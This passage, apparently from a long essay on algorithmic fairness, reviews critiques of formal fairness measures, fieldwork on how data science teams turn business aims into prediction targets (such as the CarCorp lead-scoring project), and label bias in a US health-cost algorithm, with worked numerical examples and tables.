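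Narayanan's account of bureaucracies suggests two further losses. One is the chance to work out aims while choosing a policy. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover their priorities as they compare particular policies, rather than agreeing on their values first. Machine learning usually requires somebody to state the objective in advance. In organ transplantation, Narayanan says, the move to algorithms has favoured the greatest total benefit over other moral considerations, without much public awareness or debate.

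Formalisation can also remove discretion. Viana Ferguson, a former content moderator at Facebook, found a picture of a white family with a black child and a caption implying that the child was a pet. Her manager would not take it down, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. People rather than a model were applying the rules, so the problem was the lack of room for judgement. Yet the Kentucky judges had that room, and how they used it widened a racial gap. Discretion lets staff correct a rule's errors, but it also lets them treat groups differently. Only evidence about a particular institution can show which effect is larger there.

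Defenders of formal methods, including Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, also argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. An investigator with access to a lender's model can run it on thousands of applications, change one entry and run it again, which nobody can do with a loan officer's past decisions. Narayanan agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a central, automated system than in scattered human decisions. But that advantage depends on access, and Narayanan knows of no vendor of hiring tools that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

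Formal work can serve political aims too. Rediet Abebe and colleagues wrote in a 2020 paper, which Narayanan quotes, that computing can "foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Quantitative work can even support radical conclusions, such as a general case against pretrial risk tools. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson measured the harm of detention, which earlier comparisons of judges and algorithms had left out, by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it.

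### Who chooses the objective

In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) use mathematics to criticise standard mathematical definitions of fairness. Definitions such as predictive parity compare people of equal "merit", meaning whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as productivity for an employer. An employer who could identify every productive applicant and hired exactly those people would automatically satisfy predictive parity, however unequal the result.

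Invented numbers make one of their examples easier to follow. Groups X and Y each have 100 applicants, of whom 80 are productive in X and 60 in Y. An employer who cannot tell which applicants are productive, but expects to profit from the average one, hires all 200. This fails predictive parity, because 80% of the hires from X are productive and only 60% of those from Y. With a perfect test, the employer hires only the 80 productive applicants from X and the 60 from Y. Every hire is now productive, so the policy has predictive parity, but 60 people lose the jobs they would have had, 40 of them from Y.

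Inequality outside the algorithm also matters. In another of their examples, a government ends a subsidy for hiring members of a poorer group. Predictive parity improves, but the gap in average income between the two groups doubles.

Kasy and Abebe compared three scenarios using the COMPAS data. In the first, they subtracted one point from every black defendant's score and added one to every white defendant's. In the second, they used the actual scores. In the third, they gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended and the lowest to everyone else.

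| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged black defendants who reoffended | 67% | 64% | 100% |
| Flagged white defendants who reoffended | 55% | 60% | 100% |
| Estimated average jail time, black defendants | 49.1 days | 53.0 days | 65.9 days |
| Estimated average jail time, white defendants | 36.9 days | 29.5 days | 42.9 days |
| Racial gap in jail time | 12.2 days | 23.5 days | 23.0 days |
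| Range covering the middle half of all defendants | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

Predictive parity improves at each step. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first scenario and the second, then hardly changes. Perfect prediction more than doubles the spread in jail time between individual defendants. The exercise shows that a policy can improve predictive parity while increasing inequality, but it does not show that better prediction widens racial gaps. The jail times are estimates that rest on the assumption, which Kasy and Abebe call strong, that scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics.

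Kasy and Abebe also propose a way to infer whose interests a system serves. Suppose a programme costs 1 unit per person and would bring a gain of 2 units to each member of group X and 4 units to each member of group Y. If its managers enrol only X, their choice makes sense only if they value a gain to X at least twice as much as the same gain to Y. They treat these implied values as one measure of social power.

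This criticism is about which objective people choose, so it doesn't rule out formalising a better one. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers a decision-maker whose objective is to reduce inequality, so the two aims no longer conflict. A public agency could adopt such an objective, but a lender that answers to shareholders has less reason to, and its applicants usually have no say in the choice.

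### Systems that preserve what exists

*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) argues that fairness research has inherited the limits of US anti-discrimination thinking. Both look for discrete "bad actors", consider one kind of disadvantage at a time and concentrate on a small set of goods. Hoffmann writes that people treat an injustice as "someone else's problem" when it has no single faulty part to blame.

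Considering one category at a time can miss disparities between combined groups. For example, a firm interviews 100 black women, 100 black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. It hires 40 black women, 60 black men, 60 white women and 40 white men. Half of the applicants of each race and each sex get jobs, yet black women do worse than both black men and white women. An analyst can find this by comparing the combined groups, provided that each has enough people, so formal methods can address this part of the criticism.

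Fairness measures do less well with goods that nobody records, such as dignity. Some employers make applicants play a computer game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan argues that such tests demean people even if every group gets the same scores. Employers use them mainly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and a fairness measure that covers one tool at a time misses that pattern.

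In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) calls AI "conservative" when it preserves the existing social order, whatever its makers' politics. For instance, an image search that returns mostly men for a mostly male occupation may be accurate and still help keep the occupation male. To change the search results, someone would have to say what a desirable result looks like. Equal treatment is not always desirable. In Canada, Zajko argues, treating Indigenous people exactly like other citizens amounts to a form of assimilation, whereas the country's official aim is reconciliation.

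Zajko accepts that parts of the existing order are worth keeping but objects to preserving it by default. Whether a tool preserves it depends partly on what the tool replaces. In a 2018 paper that Narayanan quotes, Kleinberg and other co-authors simulated replacing judges' bail decisions with predictions. They found that the number of people in jail could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while racial disparities also shrank. A tool that learns from existing records can therefore, at least in a simulation, reduce an inequality that human officials produce. But real judges may not use the tool as a simulation assumes, as the Kentucky case shows, and the simulation does not address whether a state should jail people for crimes they might commit.

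### Why sex is not a switch in a diagram

Many researchers have turned from comparing rates to asking what causes a disparity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, dispute an assumption behind this work. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished when men and women were compared within each department, because women more often applied to departments with more applicants per place.

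Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered causal diagrams, draws one arrow from sex to admission and another path that runs from sex through the choice of department. If S is sex, D is the department and A is admission, the diagram corresponds to two equations:

D = f(S) and A = g(S, D).

To find the direct effect of sex, an analyst holds the department (D) fixed (at mathematics, for example), switches sex (S) from female to male, and compares the chances of admission. Pearl interprets this effect as intentional discrimination. The calculation assumes modularity, meaning that each equation describes a separate mechanism, so changing one leaves the other intact.

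Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex, as a social category, is partly made up of the patterns in the diagram. They compare it to Catholicism, where going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, rather than effects of it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, part of what it means to be a woman in our society is that people associate mathematics with men. If we imagine a world where women and men apply to mathematics at equal rates, sex means something different there, so we may learn little from the result about discrimination in this world.

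They also imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would not resemble sex discrimination, because society does not organise careers, expectations and status around earlobes. They argue that the social patterns an analyst sets aside as indirect effects are what make the direct effect morally serious.

Pearl has answered earlier critics of modularity by saying that a model can include a change that nobody could make in practice. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann respond that such a change may produce a different thing, as removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule produces a hydroxide ion. They accept that an experimenter can change what a decision-maker hears about one applicant. Such an experiment can show that officials treat women worse, if they admit fewer people when the same application says "female". Even if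 they don't, the university may still be acting unjustly, for example by giving few places to the subjects that women have learned to prefer. The argument is therefore stronger against treating the direct effect as the full measure of discrimination than against measuring it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want to keep formal models and add diagrams of what makes up a social category.

### Two accusations of category error

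In June 2020, software for sharpening images turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed training photographs that were mostly of white people. His comment set off a bitter dispute on Twitter with Timnit Gebru, a leading AI researcher, and others who thought the problem went beyond data.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) argues that people in disputes about algorithmic bias use "algorithm" to mean different things. Some mean a piece of mathematics, which can no more be biased than "2 + 2 = 4", while others mean an automated decision system in use, which obviously can be. Stinson prefers an intermediate meaning, a set of rules for a particular task. The difference in meaning helps explain why each side accuses the other of a category error. Some AI researchers say that mathematics cannot be biased,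 while Selbst and colleagues say that software cannot be fair. These statements are compatible, and both leave open whether a rule harms people when an institution applies it to a task.

In 2020, for example, school boards in the Toronto area assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had none. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The data were accurate, so the problem could not have been fixed by correcting them. But Stinson also saw a university use the same rule without harm to divide students between equally good exam halls.

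Someone who favours the technical-defect reading could say the boards should have used a lottery, which would have broken the link with ethnicity but left just as many children waiting. Someone who favours the social-conditions reading could say the boards should have hired enough teachers, so that alphabetical order would have harmed nobody. Both are right, because either change would have prevented the ethnic disparity. Stinson separates the question of where a bias arises from the question of who is to blame. The same children were delayed whether the boards were careless or unlucky.

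The paper's title comes from British students who protested in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their final exams and the authorities used a model to adjust the grades their teachers had given them. Stinson argues that the problem lay in the model rather than in the historical exam results behind it, which covered every school and were arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The model tied students so closely to their school's past results that nobody could get the top grade at a school where nobody had earned it before. LeCun's explanation, that systems are biased when data are biased, does not cover this case.

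### Which claims evidence could settle

Several of the critics' claims are predictions about what people do with a system, and observation could prove them wrong.

| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| A fair score does not ensure fair decisions | Gaps between groups in a tool's recommendations and in judges' final decisions |
| A tool that is fair in one place may be unfair in another | Results from the same tool in several courts or firms |
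| Measuring one aim crowds out others | The reasons judges give for sentences before and after they start to see scores |
| Satisfying a fairness measure can increase inequality | Incomes or jail time in the whole population, ideally after random assignment to two versions of a system |
| Staff discretion corrects a model's mistakes | Outcomes in cases where staff overrode the model |
| Developers choose objectives for technical convenience | Observation of teams while they make the choice |
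| Attention to bias delays deeper reform | The progress of reform in similar places with and without bias audits |

Critics often make the last claim, but Narayanan acknowledges that it is hard to test. Places that adopt bias audits may differ in many other ways from places that do not.

More admissions data would not settle whether sex is a separate cause or a bundle of social patterns, because that is a question about concepts. Other disagreements are about values. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery, and said it had considered only efficiency and cost. White residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Researchers can measure that gap and trace it to segregation and income, but they cannot calculate how much of the country's past injustice Amazon ought to remedy. Narayanan thinks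 this question should be decided through democratic politics, and that a fairness rule the public rejects will meet fierce resistance however well scholars defend it.

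## Fieldwork on how teams turn a problem into a prediction task

Critics of formalisation say that developers often choose an objective because it is technically convenient. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied a team making that choice. In 2017 one of them spent six months as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, conducting more than 50 interviews and writing over 400 pages of notes. Their main case is a project for a subsidiary they call CarCorp.

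### From a good lead to a credit score of 500

CarCorp sells car dealers "leads", which are the contact and financial details of people who want a car loan but have a low credit score (roughly 300 to 600) or a short credit history. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, while others asked whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they narrowed quality to whether the person could get finance. Dealers had different approval rules, so one dealer might approve a person whom another had refused. The team therefore set out to predict which dealer was most likely to approve each person.

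That required records of dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed nearly two million leads in 2017 alone, but few dealers told it whom they had approved, because they had little to gain by doing so. The data scientists advised the business side to invest in collecting these records. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict from the data they already had.

The team settled on credit scores, which dealers rely on heavily in their decisions. CarCorp could not get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that did not lend. It did have approximate scores, reported as ranges, for about 10% of its leads, and it hoped a model could predict the rest. But its suppliers divided the scale differently (one might report 476 to 525 and another 451 to 500), so the team could not use the ranges as categories.

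The business analysts then suggested predicting only whether a person's score was above or below 500, because market research and trade wisdom indicated that a score above 500 greatly improved the chances of approval. This simplified the task, but it was still difficult because many people were in the 476 to 525 range and could belong to either category. The data scientist's best attempt to separate them was slightly more accurate than tossing a coin. Free tax statistics by zip code did not help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but nobody could tell whether it would help without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

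### What each version meant for applicants

Each change had an ordinary business or technical reason, and Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of any of them. But the changes affected who was likely to get a call from a dealer.

Suppose one applicant has a score of 480 and a steady job, and a particular dealer often approves people like her. CarCorp would send her details to that dealer under the first plan but discard them under the second, even though the dealer would have lent to her. Another applicant has a score of 520 but lives in an area whose residents dealers usually refuse. A model trained on dealers' decisions would predict a refusal and rank him low, whereas CarCorp would put him forward if it used the cut-off.

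The first plan gives more people a chance but reproduces the dealers' prejudices. The second might lead dealers to consider people they had overlooked, but it shuts out everyone with a score below 500. Passi and Barocas do not call either plan fairer, because that depends on whether widening access to loans matters more than countering dealers' bias. CarCorp hoped to keep its customers either way. The applicants had no part in the discussions that Passi and Barocas describe.

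Reviewing the original aim of "better leads" would not have revealed this choice, and few people would object to that aim. Passi and Barocas contrast the case with US universities that use predictions to get the most from their financial aid. Instead of giving one poor student a $20,000 scholarship, a university can offer $5,000 discounts to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. If each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, the university collects $240,000 over four years. A critic can object to the universities' aim before anyone builds a model.

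The case supports the social-conditions reading of why the team narrowed its aim more than the technical-defect reading. The reasons for the step at which applicants below 500 dropped out included the dealers' lack of incentive to share data and the legal limits on credit records, and a better algorithm would not have removed them. Someone who favours the technical-defect reading could still point to that exact step and ask the team to reverse it.

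### Do other teams work this way?

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Each described a past project and then considered possible targets for a hypothetical one. The data scientists wanted a valid target, one that captured what they cared about, but they also wanted it to be predictable and simple, need few resources and transfer easily to other places. Selbst and colleagues regard seeking this kind of transferability as a trap. When a target failed one of these criteria, the data scientists changed it in one of five ways.

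| Strategy | What the data scientist does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reuses a target from earlier work | Predicting whether applicants' college grades will average above 3.0, because other admissions teams did |
| Composing | Combines several outcomes | Measuring "academic work ethic" by comparing students' grades with the grades their test scores predict |
| Swapping | Replaces one outcome with another | Predicting kidney problems in people with diabetes, because heart problems were hard to predict |
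| Bridging | Predicts a common outcome and checks it against a rarer, better one | Using performance in an early lesson to estimate reading ability, then checking it against the few available test scores |
| Refining | Adjusts a definition in small steps | Revising the rule for identifying a disease in pets 20 to 30 times |

CarCorp's move from dealers' decisions to credit scores was a swap. Guerdan and colleagues also found that interviewees were flexible about validity but often strict about accuracy. One continued a project only if the model scored a random positive case above a random negative one at least 70% of the time. Validity has no comparable single number, so it is easier to compromise on. Teams may therefore pass over a faithful target for a less faithful one that is easier to predict.

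The work-ethic measure shows how this could disadvantage a group. A student with high test scores and modest grades gets a low rating, but the modest grades might be due to a night job rather than a lack of effort. The data scientist had some evidence for the measure, since students with low ratings were more willing to copy homework and less likely to graduate. But a night job could also make a student less likely to graduate, so the lower graduation rate does not show that the model measured effort.

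Teams did not always give in to practical pressure. Another data scientist had a model that accurately predicted test results for coeliac disease, then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill, but the clinic planned to use the model on everyone. This was a case of selective labels, which the team could not have detected from the model's accuracy. The team found no way around the problem and dropped the project.

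### Has attention to fairness moved earlier?

Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published a study in 2019 that combined interviews with an anonymous survey of 267 machine learning practitioners. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) reports that the study found researchers concentrated on removing bias from algorithms, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with checking systems when they had little demographic information.

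Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy, and teams often prioritised model performance, deadlines and unfinished features over fairness. Boufaied and colleagues also discuss vague written requirements, such as one that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A lender has to consider applicants' finances, so a developer could not tell from this requirement what to build or how to test it.

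*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, reviewing 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, teams often considered fairness only after a public complaint. Several studies from 2024 and 2025 describe teams that look for biased data and possible harm to marginalised groups while they are still formulating the problem, which would be a change since the CarCorp project. But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies often gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

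The evidence of improvement comes mostly from what practitioners say. A larger share of respondents considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in Holstein's study, but the two surveys sampled different people. Another researcher avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that their field had come to take ethics more seriously. Neither result shows that teams now choose different targets.

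US lenders are a useful test because the law has forbidden them to discriminate for about 50 years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a unit responsible for preventing discrimination, which firms outside these laws often lack. But many lenders separate the people who build a model from those who test it for bias, partly to keep modellers from using data on race. At some, the modellers may not see the test results. One engineer said they "would just be told to change the model" without learning how.

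The modellers choose the target before such a test takes place. Most interviewees said the main way to reduce a disparity was to remove one input feature at a time and retrain, which leaves the target unchanged. Business executives then decide whether a less discriminatory version is worth any loss of performance. One lender considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group were no worse than past rates. Using that check means assuming that default is the right thing to predict. The law has made lenders test for bias, but they can follow these procedures without reconsidering what their models predict.

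### Teams that build on language models

A team that builds a product on a language model often starts with one that another company has trained, so it may never choose a training label. It still has to decide what a good answer is. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom worked mainly on classification. Most of the others worked on products that answer questions, hold conversations, or summarise or write text. They had to assess qualities that depended on the product and were often hard to define, so they looked for a measurable substitute when testing the finished product rather than when choosing a training label.

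Ready-made tests often do not solve this problem. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems based on language models. The practitioners often could not use public tests for representational harms, such as stereotyping or demeaning a group, because the tests did not measure what they needed or because of practical and institutional obstacles. Deng and colleagues report that practitioners also struggle to define "fair output" when a system can produce almost any text and it is unclear which groups it affects. Interviews like these reveal the problems practitioners notice, but an observer might also see compromises practitioners no longer think about.

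### How much fieldwork can show

Researchers have paid little attention to problem formulation. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) searched eight conferences over five years, along with Google Scholar, and found about 1,000 papers on fairness. About 300 of them examined how a choice at a particular stage of development causes unfairness or how to address it. Most of the effort went into statistical modelling, and problem formulation was among the areas with "light-to-no coverage". The reviewers suspect that researchers avoid it because it offers fewer chances for new theory or quantitative results.

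They also found that turning a problem into a prediction task is hard to think about. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, 37 students who had already taken a machine learning course spent half an hour analysing an application in small groups. Some of those who chose organ transplants wanted to predict who should receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who would receive one. A model trained on past transplants learns to predict who would receive one, including any unfairness in how hospitals chose patients. The half-hour exercise provides little evidence of how well a professional team would do over several months.

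Through fieldwork, researchers can learn about alternatives that are not visible in the finished system. An auditor who saw only CarCorp's last model would find a tool for sorting people by credit score and would not know that the team had first planned to match them with dealers. However, fieldwork cannot show how common such changes are. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects but chose this one because the change to the problem was especially visible. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work. Only nine included participants from Asia.

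The CarCorp case also doesn't show how much disparity a reformulation might cause, because the company stopped before the model affected anyone. Such effects can be large. Black, Naidu and colleagues cite research on US tax audits in which a model that predicted how much tax a person had failed to report selected very different people from a model that predicted whether the amount exceeded a threshold. A similar comparison at CarCorp would have required running both versions on the same applicants, but the company never had enough data on the dealers' decisions to build the first version.

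## Checking the recorded label against what it stands for

CarCorp's staff knew that a credit score above 500 was not the same as a good lead, but they had no second record of the applicants to show how much the two differed. Where a second record exists, researchers can compare a label with what it stands for. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) borrows this method from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology.

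### How social scientists test a measure

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish a construct, such as social status, from its operationalisation, the observable quantities and assumptions that a researcher uses in its place. A researcher who measures status by income assumes that income is a good enough guide to it. This measure would underestimate the status of an artist with a fortune but a low income.

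The researcher also has to assume something about errors. If someone measures a person's height repeatedly with a ruler, the nth result is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random, the average of many results comes close to h. But averaging does not remove an error that depends on who the person is. On dating websites, for example, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. An analyst who treated the errors as random would overestimate the difference in height between men and women.

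A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result means what its users think it means. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity, each of which is a matter of degree. The table applies them to value-added models, which many US school districts use to rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. The entries for predictive and hypothesis validity are partly hypothetical.

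| Test | Question | Value-added scores |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Test scores have some connection with teaching, but a jump from 6 to 96 is hard to believe |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | The models assume that test scores capture everything that makes a teacher effective |
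| Convergent validity | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | One teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other construct? | One widely used system gave lower scores at schools with more poor and non-white pupils, so it may partly measure pupils' circumstances |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Pupils of high-scoring teachers should be more likely to finish school |
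| Hypothesis validity | Does it support reasonable theories about the construct? | Scores should rise as new teachers gain experience, but such unstable scores may not show this |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools have fired teachers over low scores, and others have begun to teach to the test |

Machine learning developers usually check instead whether the model predicts the same label on records it has not seen. A model can pass that check even when the label is a poor measure of what it stands for. Comparing the model with a similar one may not reveal this either, since two risk scores trained on arrests can agree closely without measuring crime well.

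### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra help to its sickest patients and uses predicted spending as a proxy for illness. It has two equally ill groups of 100 patients. In each group, 20 people have one chronic condition, 20 have two, and so on up to five. But the health system spends $1,000 a year per condition on patients in group A and only $800 on those in group B, who find it harder to see a doctor. A model predicts everyone's spending without error, and the hospital helps everyone whose predicted spending is at least $4,000.

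A patient in group A reaches $4,000 with four conditions, so 40 people in that group get help. In group B, four conditions cost only $3,200, so a patient needs five to reach $4,000, and 20 people get help. Each condition costs $1,000 in group A and $800 in group B, so someone in group B has to be 25% sicker to get the same score (1,000/800 = 1.25).

If the hospital compared predictions with actual spending, it would find no fault in the model. Everyone with a score of $4,000 goes on to cost $4,000, so the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups and no other algorithm could predict spending more accurately.

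### The health-cost algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a disparity of almost exactly this size in a commercial product that US health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the US each year.

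The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and past costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for those above the 55th.

Researchers usually have to study commercial systems from outside, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label for 6,079 black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. They also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the scores with illness as well as cost.

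At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The difference in the diabetes measure alone corresponds to a 30% difference in the risk of death, according to earlier research.

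Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The disparity arose because care for black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year between patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 between patients with the same specific illnesses. Less of the spending on black patients went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

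To estimate how many places in the programme were affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A hospital could not expect so large a change from a new label, because the simulation used illnesses recorded during the year the algorithm was meant to predict. A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each.

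| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of these labels, because the programme is partly meant to save money and all three models were reasonably good at finding both patients with high costs and sick patients. But the share of black patients nearly doubled between the first label and the last.

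Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test used existing records, so it did not measure whether patients became healthier. The manufacturer had not yet put the new label into use when the paper appeared.

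### What each reading makes of the case

This case is close to an ideal example for those who favour the technical-defect reading. Investigators traced the fault to one component, and replacing that component removed most of the measured disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable", and their fix did not need a new statistical technique.

Someone who favours the social-conditions reading would ask why the label was wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that poorer patients have difficulty getting transport, time off work or childcare, even when insured. They also cite evidence about how doctors treat black patients and about distrust of the health system. In one trial, black patients randomly assigned to a black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Benjamin (2019), in *Assessing risk, automating racism*, imagines a hospital using such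 a tool on Henrietta Lacks, a black cancer patient of the 1950s. The tool underestimates her needs because hospitals have spent less on patients like her, and staff send her home.

Both accounts are correct about the cause, because this disparity would not have arisen if the health system had spent equally on equally sick people or if the manufacturer had predicted illness well. They differ over what remains to be done, because a new label changes who gets into the programme but does not directly make it easier for anyone else to see a doctor.

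The case also counts against strong versions of both readings. Most of the disparity in the scores went away without any reform of American health care. But the original algorithm would have passed the usual technical tests, including a comparison of predicted and actual costs by race. To find the fault, someone had to know or suspect that equal spending did not mean equal illness.

### Better labels can be wrong too

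A count of chronic conditions also depends on contact with doctors, because it includes only conditions that have been diagnosed. If black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap was larger than the study found. Even a physical measurement can be wrong more often for one group. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes how pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin, differ in accuracy between racial groups.

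*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) tests a way to correct for missed diagnoses, using data that show who actually had diabetes. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk. An ordinary regression predicted diabetes less well when it included people's insurance status. A measurement model that treated poor access to care as a possible reason for a missing diagnosis estimated the risk accurately.

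*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) explains when extra information can make a prediction worse. Suppose two patients have the same number of diagnoses, but one lives beside a clinic and the other lives hours away. The distant patient sees doctors less often, so she probably has more undiagnosed illness and will probably cost less next year. A model trained on costs would use her address to lower her score, even though her distance from the clinic suggests that she needs more help.

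Their rule is to leave out a feature if its relationships with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs among people who are alike in the model's other features. They prove that this reduces the average squared error when the model's prediction is linear in that feature. If the label differs from the truth only by random error, extra information generally helps, as most developers expect.

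Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on a synthetic version of the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They built two models to predict costs, one using all 150 available features and the other using only the 128 that described current health, which left out past costs and demographic details. For a programme of any size, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more black patients. A developer who has only a flawed label can therefore reduce the harm it does. But applying the rule requires some knowledge of how the records were produced, because the rule depends on how a feature relates to an outcome that the developer usually cannot see.

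*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that needed records from only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to detect the problem with the cost label. The method also helped to choose a fairer label, but it works by comparing existing labels, and many organisations have only one. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (Jacobs, 2021) gives the example of an employer that uses past salary as a proxy for an employee's quality. The employer would carry existing pay gaps into its hiring and promotion decisions, and it may have no better record of quality to compare with salary. This lack of alternative labels is one reason why the health case is so well known, and why nobody can say how often a label causes a disparity this large.

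### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A lender has a different problem, called selective labels, because it has no outcomes for the people it refused. The table shows what the lender in the earlier example could know about its 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 468 | 224 |
| Approved, defaulted | 12 | 16 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 120 | 160 |
| Possible base rate of default | 2% to 22% | 4% to 44% |
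| Possible false positive rate | 0% to 20% | 0% to 42% |

The lower end of each base rate assumes that everyone refused would have repaid, and the upper end assumes that they would all have defaulted. The real false positive rates were 13% and 30%, but the lender cannot tell from these records which group's rate was higher. The records give no information about predictive parity, because the share of refusals that were correct could be anything from 0% to 100%. The lender can still compare selection rates.

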